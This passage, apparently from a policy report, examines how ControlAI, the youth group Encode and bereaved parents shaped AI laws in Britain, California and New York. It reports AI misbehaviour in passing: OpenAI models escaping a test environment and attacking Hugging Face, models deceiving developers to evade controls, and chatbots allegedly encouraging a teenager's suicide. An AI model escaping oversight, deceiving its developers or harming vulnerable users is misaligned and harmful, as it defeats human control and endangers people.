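The clause would have allowed regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important network, and that this posed a "catastrophic risk", such as severe, large-scale harm to human life. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and practise using it. The minister would have had to report to Parliament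 within seven days. A company whose premises the government closed could have gone to the High Court.

The definition covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. Read literally, that leaves out a model that escapes while a company is still testing it in private. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an escape of this kind, in which its models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

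MPs debated the clause on 16 June. Melanie Ward, a Labour MP, argued that "we must be able to switch off those systems if we need to". According to Hansard (2026), she mentioned constituents who opposed a local data centre and others who wanted a ban on social media for under-16s, but none who had written about superintelligence. Sobel asked the minister for a meeting to discuss the idea further. The House voted down three other amendments that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), but did not vote on new clause 12, and the bill went to the Lords without it.

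Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who also supports ControlAI's campaign, proposed a version there in early September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) reports that the government rejected the idea on 11 September, arguing that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. That is true, and it seriously limits what any national shutdown power can do, but it isn't an argument against being able to stop an attack that an AI system is running from a British data centre.

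On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment to the same bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The amendment is closer to a separate June proposal that would have sent data on AI incidents to the AI Security Institute than to a shutdown power.

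### The ban and the missing AI bill

ControlAI wrote the full Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, and Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK, restrict the technologies that could lead to it and commit the country to seeking an international ban. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

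It is a private member's bill, proposed by a backbencher rather than the government, and such bills rarely become law. The government declined to support it but was "exploring" narrower action, according to a same-day report, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Parliament scheduled the next debate on it for 13 November.

Measured against the steps of influence, the campaign clearly won legislators' attention and put superintelligence on Parliament's agenda. The timing suggests that it was an important cause, because the Lords debates and the first shutdown amendment came months before OpenAI's models escaped in July and before the insider warnings of September. Without ControlAI, Parliament would probably not have considered that amendment in spring 2026. The group also wrote legislative text, but Parliament hasn't adopted any of it, and the group hasn't yet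 won a decision from the government.

The campaign's effect on ministers is much harder to judge. In July Sobel called for AI safety to be part of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that controlling AI would be the main goal of that presidency. This was close to Sobel's request, but Burnham cited the AI Security Institute's view that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. By then he had also seen the summer's escapes and the warnings from inside the companies, so he might well have chosen the same goal without ControlAI.

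Labour has not fulfilled its promise of binding regulation, the one thing the statement asks for. The next King's Speech, in which the government announces its planned laws, is unlikely before late 2027, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

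## Encode: young people and the California AI safety bills

Unlike ControlAI, which has won signatures and debates in Britain but no law, the campaign group Encode has helped to pass one in California. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in 2020, when she was 15, and it later co-sponsored two state bills on catastrophic risks from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Encode's press release *New open letter raises the pressure on OpenAI to answer key questions* (2025) still described the group as youth-led. By then it also had a general counsel and a hired lobbyist, so it is hard to tell how much youth contributed to its success.

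### The campaign against Proposition 25

In 2018 California's legislature voted to abolish cash bail, the money that defendants pay to stay out of jail before trial. An algorithm would instead estimate how likely each defendant was to miss court or commit another crime. The bail industry forced a referendum on the law, and Californians voted on it as Proposition 25 in November 2020.

Revanur had come across a 2016 ProPublica investigation that found racial bias in a similar algorithm. She and 15 other teenagers campaigned against the law by writing opinion articles, arranging phone banks and holding events, according to Mic's *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech*. Voters rejected the law by 56% to 44%.

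The teenagers almost certainly didn't decide the result. The "no" side won by about 2.1 million votes, so more than a million people would have had to switch for the law to survive. The bail industry and law enforcement groups also campaigned against it, as Piedmont Exedra's *What the failure of Prop. 25 means for racial justice in California* (2020) describes. Encode's argument about biased algorithms also appeared in Human Rights Watch's *Californians Should Reject Proposition 25*, published in July 2020. The result left cash bail in place, which Human Rights Watch also considered unjust.

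The campaign left behind an organisation, Encode, which had 250 members after about a year. TIME reported 800 members in 30 countries in 2023. That summer Revanur helped organise an open letter asking Congress and the White House to put more young people on AI advisory boards. Soon afterwards she attended a discussion on AI hosted by Vice President Kamala Harris. This was attention from a senior policymaker, but no policy change seems to have followed.

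Revanur's view of the danger changed too. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, she said that in 2020 she had mainly feared that people would trust AI systems that weren't good enough. Her friends' worries about far more capable AI didn't persuade her, but using ChatGPT in her first year at university did.

### SB 1047 and what a co-sponsor does

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author, and an outside organisation that formally backs it is called a sponsor, or a co-sponsor if there are several. Sponsors have no vote, but they typically suggest wording, find witnesses and collect letters of support. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode also took part in many of the negotiations over SB 1047 and SB 53, and that outside groups rarely get to do this in other states.

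Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. He got the idea for SB 1047 after attending "AI salons", where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology, according to a New York Times report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*. The blog post, which relies largely on anonymous supporters of the bill, adds that the blogger's former girlfriend explained AI risk to Wiener. She hadn't known states had senators, and she planned what to say on the drive to his office. Months later she heard he had taken her words to heart. If the story is accurate, a single conversation may have helped put the issue on the agenda, although Wiener was hearing similar things at the salons.

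According to the same post, much of the bill's detail and support came from its three co-sponsors. They were Encode, the Center for AI Safety (a research and advocacy group), and Economic Security Project Action (a progressive group that wanted a public computing cluster for researchers).

SB 1047 covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 100 trillion trillion calculations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the whole system down before training such a model. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and they could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor. If a model caused deaths or serious damage,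 the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill. Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and so did Anthropic after winning changes. Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. The Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9.

Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He wrote that it covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored how risky a particular use was. That reasoning looks weak in hindsight, because SB 53, which he later signed, uses the same computing threshold and imposes its main duties only on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. He also wrote that the rules needed a firmer basis in evidence, which was more consistent with his next step of asking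 a group of experts for a report. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* attributes the veto to industry pressure, which would also explain why he accepted the much less demanding SB 53.

### How Encode gained access

Opponents called Revanur's group "backpack kids", according to Anita Chabria's *Tech bros hate this college student*, a Los Angeles Times column from September 2025. Chabria quotes Lea-Ann Tratten, a lobbyist Encode hired in 2024, who recalled lawmakers' early attitude as "who are you, you're nothing" and said the group now had "an equal seat at the table" with the technology companies.

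Chabria attributes this to persistence. Encode was paying Tratten, so her praise is hardly independent. Hiring her probably helped too, because an experienced lobbyist knows whom to call when a committee is about to amend a bill, and a student may not learn that until after the vote.

When Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, Encode also published endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in modern AI. A legislator who doubted a 20-year-old's judgment of the risk could rely on theirs instead.

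Other allies brought political influence. Revanur says Encode spent a lot of time persuading labour unions and Hollywood actors to support SB 1047. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, complained that some of the actors dismissed catastrophic risk and supported the bill because they disliked AI in general. This is a drawback of a broad coalition, because a legislator may assume that all the actors fear a catastrophe when many of them fear for their jobs.

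Young volunteers seem to have had less influence than one might expect. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode could get many of them to call their members of Congress, but that it was hard to turn the calls into political results and not worth the effort. Calls to state legislators may achieve more, as they seem to have in the Michigan experiment. Revanur also disliked claiming to speak for a generation whose views on AI were varied and often vague. Encode says it now employs policy staff in Washington and Sacramento. It also helps people with a direct stake, such as bereaved parents, speak for themselves.

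### What SB 53 kept and lost

Newsom's experts published their report in June 2025. In July Wiener added many of their recommendations to SB 53, and in early September he narrowed the bill to meet companies' objections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the cuts:

- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
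- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.
- The attorney general lost the power to update which developers the law covers. A state department now makes recommendations to the legislature instead.

Large developers must still publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they release a new model, developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers.

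The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Read literally, that clause wouldn't cover an escape like the one by OpenAI's models in July 2026 if nobody got hurt. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. A company might have to report such an escape under that clause, but only if the deception clearly increased the risk of a catastrophe.

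In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did. The law can therefore stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety plans, but it doesn't require those plans to meet any particular standard. Revanur accepts that the law's direct effect is limited, and thinks its main value is that California now has officials whose job includes monitoring these risks.

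### Would SB 53 have passed without Encode?

*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) credits Senator Scott Wiener and the expert group but doesn't mention Encode. This is weak evidence about Encode's influence, because governors have reasons to thank their own advisers. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* (Senator Wiener's office) does name Encode as a sponsor, after a long list of endorsements from researchers and company founders.

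Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the experts' recommendations on transparency and whistleblowers became the core of SB 53, and that new AI models had already made legislators more anxious. But she argues that Newsom convened the experts because of SB 1047. The timing supports her argument, since he announced their work on the day he vetoed the bill.

That shows SB 1047 mattered, but not that Encode did. The bill passed each chamber with eight votes to spare, so it would have failed without Encode only if the group had secured at least nine of the votes in one chamber. The unions and actors may have swayed some legislators, but there is no evidence that they swayed that many. The bill's determined author and two other co-sponsors would also have carried on without Encode.

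The Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none, so the main obstacle was the governor. The two things most likely to have changed his mind were the bill's lighter requirements and his own experts' report. Companies had a large influence on lightening the requirements, since the bill lost its audit provision even though the experts had stressed independent evaluation.

Encode's strongest claim to have influenced the bill concerns its coverage of models used inside AI companies. Companies often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them. Revanur says that industry lobbyists tried to remove these models from the bill, and that it covers them mainly because Encode negotiated hard. The official analysis shows a compromise in which large developers must regularly summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but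 the public can't see the summaries.

Encode plausibly changed the text here, though Revanur is the only source for its part in this, and the experts had also called for oversight of internal testing. But expert support hadn't been enough to save the audits, so someone probably had to fight for this provision too. Newsom would probably have signed a similar transparency law without Encode.

### New York's RAISE Act

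New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and its sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, spent the rest of the year trying to get Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, they cited the California law as proof that such safeguards were possible (New York State Senate, *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible*, 2025).

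New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the legislators' RAISE Act with an almost exact copy of California's law, as City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports. Lobbyists had argued that states should have uniform rules, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The legislators won back some of what her proposal had cut, and she signed the bill on 19 December 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendments that put the deal into effect in 2026.

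| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers spending at least $100 million on computing | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on releasing unsafe models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
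| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's final law, the RAISE Act, is stricter than California's SB 53 in a few ways. Developers must report an incident as soon as they reasonably believe one has happened. They must also explain in detail how they "handle" risks, while SB 53 requires them to explain how they "approach" them. A new state office will enforce the law from January 2027 and can write further rules. But unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act doesn't protect whistleblowers.

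Revanur argues that one state's law makes it easier for the next state to go further. New York is a partial counterexample, because Hochul used SB 53 to weaken a stronger bill. Illinois fits her argument better. In 2026 its legislature passed a bill, supported by OpenAI, that requires the outside audits California had dropped. SB 53 seems to have made it easier for other states to pass a law, while giving cautious governors a weaker text to copy.

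Encode's own effect in New York is hard to isolate. The group published answers to the industry's arguments, but many others were campaigning too. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) highlighted a letter to Hochul from more than 150 parents.

Encode also helped defend state AI laws in 2025, when Congress considered a plan to block states from regulating AI for ten years. It led five open letters on behalf of more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. Encode calls its role "instrumental". It may have been instrumental within the coalition, but 260 state lawmakers had also written to Congress, and the plan would probably have met fierce resistance without Encode. Revanur points out that it is much easier to unite people against a proposal than behind one.

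### Whether teenagers know enough to judge AI risk

Early recruits often told Encode that they didn't know much about computer science. According to Mic, the group answered that people don't need a degree to talk about something that affects them every day. This argument works well for questions such as whether a school should use facial recognition, but less well for the chance that a future model will escape human control, which nobody can judge from daily life.

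*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguishes two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is enough knowledge to do a field's work, such as designing an experiment that tests whether a model deceives its users. Interactional expertise is enough knowledge to discuss that work competently with the people who do it, and people acquire it by spending a long time with them. Collins, who had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, later answered technical questions alongside one of them, and most of the physicists who judged the answers couldn't tell which were his.

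Negotiating a bill mostly requires interactional expertise. A negotiator has to notice that a clause about "deployed" models leaves out models a company uses only internally, and understand why that matters, but doesn't need to know how to train a model. Collins and Evans also separate technical questions from political ones. Engineers can better estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but they have no special right to decide how much of that risk everyone else should accept.

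People can repeat a scientific finding without either kind of expertise, and the Proposition 25 campaign shows the danger of doing so. ProPublica had found that an algorithm wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. By 2017 statisticians had shown that if two groups reoffend at different rates, a label that is equally reliable for both will generally produce this kind of gap.

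Suppose that in both groups, 60% of the people labelled high risk reoffend and 10% of those labelled low risk do. In the first group, 50 of every 100 people reoffend, so 80 of the 100 must have the high-risk label, and 32 of those 80 won't reoffend. In the second group, 20 of every 100 reoffend, so only 20 have the label, and 8 of them won't reoffend. The label is equally reliable in both groups, but it's wrongly given to 32 of the 50 people who don't reoffend in the first group (64%) and 8 of the 80 in the second (10%).

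Such a gap therefore doesn't prove that the designers made a mistake, though the algorithm could still be unfair. Which kind of error is worse is a political question, and a 15-year-old can have a reasonable opinion on it, but campaigners should know there is a trade-off.

The best-known case of lay people gaining a say in science is AIDS activism, which the sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996). In the late 1980s, activists who mostly had no scientific training taught themselves virology and the statistics of drug trials. They objected that trials often barred patients from taking other medicines they needed, and warned that desperate patients would break the rules. Some patients did, for instance by sharing pills so that nobody received only a placebo. Researchers loosened some of the rules, and activists won seats on the committees of the government's main network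 for AIDS trials.

In some ways, Encode's history resembles that of the activists Epstein studied. Encode learned specialists' language, found sympathetic experts and moved from protest into negotiation. It also drifted away from its early volunteers, and Epstein found a similar gap growing between activists who had mastered the science and those who hadn't.

But the AIDS activists had two advantages that Encode lacked. Researchers needed patients' cooperation, because a trial can't produce results without willing participants, whereas OpenAI can train a model without Encode's help. Patients also knew things about life in a trial that the researchers didn't. Young people may know a lot about how teenagers use chatbots, but being young gives them almost no insight into whether a frontier model will resist being shut down.

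Revanur led an AI campaign group for about two years before she stopped dismissing advanced AI, which is some evidence for the objection. But ChatGPT also surprised many specialists, and supporting SB 53, like signing ControlAI's statement, didn't require certainty about the danger.

### Funding and the OpenAI subpoena

Critics can also ask whose views a youth group with wealthy donors represents. On its *Donate* page, Encode says it does not take money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at frontier AI companies, though it accepts donations from those companies' other employees. Its funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which both work on catastrophic risks.

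The ban on executives' money doesn't cover investors. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also backs ControlAI and was an early investor in Anthropic, which supported SB 53. Encode should be open about this, but the bill gave Anthropic little obvious advantage, since its main rivals already published similar safety plans. Funders' interests may also have shifted Encode's focus from biased algorithms to catastrophic risk. Revanur attributes the change to ChatGPT, and no public evidence contradicts her.

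In the summer of 2025, as SB 53 neared its final votes, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, during dinner and handed him a subpoena from OpenAI. According to Chabria, the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding Encode, and demanded Encode's communications about the bill. Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a for-profit business, and Encode had filed a brief in the case raising its own concerns about the plan. Revanur said that Encode had no affiliation with Musk. OpenAI described the subpoena as routine.

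It was reasonable to ask whether an opponent in a lawsuit was secretly paying a group that had joined the case, but demanding the group's messages about a state safety bill was much harder to justify. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the group feared its private conversations with legislators would leak and had to take precautions during the negotiations. A smaller group might have stopped speaking out under the same pressure.

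The subpoena didn't stop the bill, and it made Encode better known, because Calvin's account of it on social media received about 6 million views. Revanur also took it as a sign that powerful people were taking the group seriously. But OpenAI may have been more interested in Musk than in Encode, so the subpoena is weak evidence of the group's influence. Revanur later issued a conciliatory statement in which she called OpenAI's concerns about collusion reasonable. She defends the statement by saying that Encode has to deal with the company in every state where the group supports a bill. One drawback of being an insider is that a group that wants to keep its place in negotiations has reason to soften its criticism.

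### The teenagers' mock Senate

Other young people have tried to write AI rules without lobbyists. In late July 2026, 98 teenagers selected by school leaders and representing all 50 states met in a replica of the US Senate chamber in Boston to draft a bill on AI in schools. After a weekend of committee work and amendments, they passed the Students First Act 82 to 16, as NPR's *Congress hasn't passed AI rules for schools* reports.

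The bill would ban AI in all graded tests and let teachers ask for an oral defence of work they suspect a student produced with AI. If detection software flagged any work, two school officials would have to review it. The teenagers argued hard over what a school chatbot should do when a student turns to it for emotional support. Some wanted those conversations to stay private, but others worried about students at risk of suicide. The final text requires the chatbot to alert school staff.

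These students resemble Epstein's patients more than Encode does. Unlike many of the adults who write school policies, they know how their classmates use AI and how it feels to be wrongly accused of cheating. But their bill has no legal force, and no member of the real Senate has to read it. Encode had less direct experience of what it wanted to regulate, but it was working with a senator who could introduce a bill.

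The School Superintendents Association, which helped host the event, plans to send the text to its 10,000 members. They can change school rules without waiting for Congress, and many are writing AI policies now, so the teenagers could still affect decisions in some districts.

Official youth panels give young people a more regular way to reach policymakers, but there is little evidence that any government has changed an AI rule because of one.

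## Parents' testimony and laws on AI chatbots

Bereaved parents asked Congress and the California legislature how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal student long before the teenagers in Boston debated the question. The parents had no professional standing in AI, but between October 2025 and October 2026, California and New York enacted three laws on how chatbots treat minors, and two US Senate committees unanimously approved federal bills.

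### How parents became witnesses

Megan Garcia of Florida sued the chatbot company Character Technologies in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that year after a ten-month relationship with one of its Character.AI chatbots, according to Government Technology. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) reports that she was the first person in the United States to sue an AI company for wrongful death over a suicide. In January 2026 she agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death.

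Matthew and Maria Raine of California sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. He had first used ChatGPT for homework. The Raines allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm in real time but never ended a conversation or alerted his parents. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. Nhando describes similar suits by the families of a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old.

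Suing gave these parents a power that most non-experts lack, because a company has to respond to a lawsuit even if it would ignore a letter from a worried mother.

Garcia and Matthew Raine testified at a Senate hearing on 16 September 2025. Garcia said she had thought her son was using "something like a video game". Raine described a "homework helper" that had turned into a "suicide coach", according to CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots*. Garcia also testified at several California hearings in 2025, and Maria Raine did so in 2026. Maria Raine is a clinical social worker, so she knew far more than most witnesses about suicide, though not about language models. She told state senators she had come "because AI technology killed my son", according to a CalMatters transcript.

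### What California did

State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025. It covered companion chatbots, which can keep up a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in *Companion chatbots* (2025) would have required companies to hire outside auditors, remind every user at least every three hours that the chatbot wasn't human, and avoid unpredictable rewards that keep people talking.

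Legislators later removed the audits and the limits on rewards from SB 243. They kept the three-hourly reminders only for users the company knows are minors, and exempted some video games and smart speakers. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support, as Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. Some industry groups came to favour SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064, a stricter bill that Common Sense Media had sponsored.

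Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. Companies must now have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. Anyone injured because a company broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, a release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, Garcia says the law ensures that a companion chatbot can't talk to a child about suicide. That is too optimistic, because a company can have a protocol and still run a chatbot that sometimes fails.

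It is too early to tell how well SB 243 works. Companies don't have to file annual reports until July 2027. In the summer of 2026, industry groups argued that nobody had yet fully implemented or enforced the law, according to *Companion chatbots* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a follow-up bill.

Hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064. It would have banned companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations with a child. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), Newsom wrote that such broad restrictions could amount to a total ban on minors using the chatbots. He promised to help develop another bill the next year.

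Common Sense Media then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. They paused it after child safety groups and others objected that the legislature should handle the issue. Padilla and two Assembly members built on the measure's framework in new bills, and Newsom signed one of them, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Legislators named it Adam's Law. OpenAI supported it even though the Raines had sued the company.

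Adam's Law requires chatbot companies to limit how long minors can use their products and to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law also requires annual risk assessments and independent audits (Mondaq, *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*). Legislators had cut an audit requirement from SB 243 less than a year earlier.

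### What the federal government and the companies did

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced an inquiry on 11 September 2025, the day California's legislature finished work on SB 243. The FTC demanded information from seven companies about how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. Such an inquiry can lead to a report or enforcement, but it doesn't require companies to change their products.

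Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, the month after Hawley chaired the parents' hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026, with several bereaved parents in the room. Before the vote, senators narrowed its age-check requirement to companion chatbots, as Newsmax reports in *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). In June the sponsor of the House version was still trying to get a committee session for it.

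The CHATBOT Act, from Senator Ted Cruz and three colleagues, would give parents control over their children's accounts instead of banning companion chatbots for minors. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August 2026.

| Measure | Main contents | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | Suicide protocols, reminders for minors, right to sue | In force since January 2026 |
| AB 1064, California | No companion chatbots for minors if certain harms are foreseeable | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 |
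| Adam's Law, California | Time limits, alerts to parents, risk assessments, audits | Newsom signed it in September 2026 |
| New York's 2026 law | Age checks, no human-like companion features for minors | Hochul signed it in October 2026; takes effect in January 2027 |
| GUARD Act, federal | Age checks, no companion chatbots for minors, fines of up to $250,000 | Awaiting a Senate vote after committee approval in April 2026 |
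| CHATBOT Act, federal | Family accounts, parental consent for teenagers, protective default settings | Awaiting a Senate vote after committee approval in August 2026 |

A bill that wins a unanimous committee vote can still fail to become law. In 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which covers social media, but the bill stalled in the House. In 2026 the House passed its own version, which the Senate sponsor called "toothless", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

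The companies acted faster than Congress. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in late September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. In October, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits probably influenced these changes more than the testimony did, because they threatened the companies with damages, but regulators and senators were also pressing the companies.

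### Why legislators listened

These parents described something that had already happened to a particular child using a particular product, whereas acting on most warnings about advanced AI requires a legislator to accept a forecast. They also pointed towards a narrow remedy, which is that a company could warn someone when its software flags hundreds of messages about self-harm. People can understand that without knowing how a language model works.

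Maria Raine didn't have to explain how chatbots are trained to describe what had happened to her son. Committee staff supplied the technical explanation. *Companion chatbots* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a 2026 bill, explains that developers use people's feedback to train models to be helpful, which can make the models too eager to agree. It cites a study which found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did.

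California legislators seem to have responded to Garcia partly as parents themselves. She lives in Florida, so fear of losing votes can't explain her influence there. "This is all personal," Newsom said when he signed Adam's Law, referring to his four children. Several lawmakers took their own children out of school to attend the signing, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026).

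The parents who testified about chatbots also had allies with lobbying experience. CBS News reports in *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* that Juliana Arnold, whose daughter died in 2022 after meeting a man through social media, had spent many hours in courtrooms and the California Capitol.

### Did the parents cause the laws?

Garcia's lawsuit and the publicity around it are the most likely reason companion chatbots reached California's agenda. Padilla introduced SB 243 three months after Garcia sued. Adam Raine's death and the Senate hearing came too late to have prompted the bill, since Raine died after it was introduced and the hearing took place five days after the legislature passed it. No outside group sponsored the bill. In the California Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), Padilla writes that the death in Florida made it "evident just how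 dangerous this technology can be for children". Padilla was also worried about how many teenagers were using companion chatbots. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers, 72% had tried one.

Garcia testified after SB 243 was introduced, and legislators may have passed it even without her testimony. The first committee approved it 12–0, and the final votes were 59–1 and 33–3. Her testimony also didn't keep the audits in the bill. New York had enacted similar rules earlier in 2025, which shows that concern had spread beyond Padilla's office and casts doubt on his description of SB 243 as the first law of its kind in the nation.

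Supporters of the vetoed bill, AB 1064, cited the deaths of both Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. If the parents' stories had been enough, Newsom would probably have signed both bills. He signed the lighter one, whose final amendments his office had helped to shape, and vetoed the one that industry groups were fighting with advertisements and letters. His stated reason for the veto closely matched the groups' objections. The parents seem to have made it hard for him to do nothing, while the companies had more influence over how strict a law he would sign.

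The Raines probably had more effect on the 2026 law. Maria Raine testified for it and campaigned with the legislators who introduced it, and her son's name made it harder to oppose. But Newsom would probably have signed some chatbot law that year without them. He had already promised a bill, and OpenAI wanted one. Even the California Chamber of Commerce, in *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), called the bill "an important step in the right direction" while demanding amendments. Social media companies were also losing in court, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle claims that it had harmed children.

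He would have been much less likely to do so if no family had sued or spoken out. Legislators, the press and Common Sense Media all relied on the families' cases, including during the fight over AB 1064 that led to Newsom's promise. The parents affected the attention the issue received, the legislative agenda and the decision. Their effect on the legislative text is harder to see, except perhaps in the alerts to parents.

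The congressional bills that followed the hearing don't match the testimony especially well. Nhando notes that neither the GUARD Act nor the CHATBOT Act, as introduced, would have required a company to act on any of the 377 flagged messages. The Commerce Committee's version of the CHATBOT Act would at least require reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from materially assisting suicide, according to EIN Presswire's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

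### The risk of making rules from tragedies

One objection is that a few terrible cases are a poor basis for rules that affect millions of children. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns against moral panic and describes a "legislative reflex" that follows every new technology. By then, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, many of which copied ideas from social media laws that Ambrose considers ineffective.

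Legislators also hear from an unrepresentative group. Parents whose child died have a strong reason to testify, while a teenager whom a chatbot persuaded to call a helpline will probably never tell anyone. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that in one year chatbots make things worse for 10 suicidal teenagers and lead 30 others to seek help. A ban would protect the 10 but could leave the 30 worse off, and legislators who heard only from the families of the 10 would not know this.

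Broad wording can also cover harmless conversations. Opponents of AB 1064 objected to a clause about chatbots putting a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy. They questioned how it would apply to a seven-year-old who asks about Santa Claus.

Supporters can reply that these are no longer isolated cases. Several families have each described a child who confided in a chatbot for months without the parents' knowledge. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million ChatGPT users a week sent messages with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. How a chatbot responds to such messages therefore matters to a great many people, although the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed these users.

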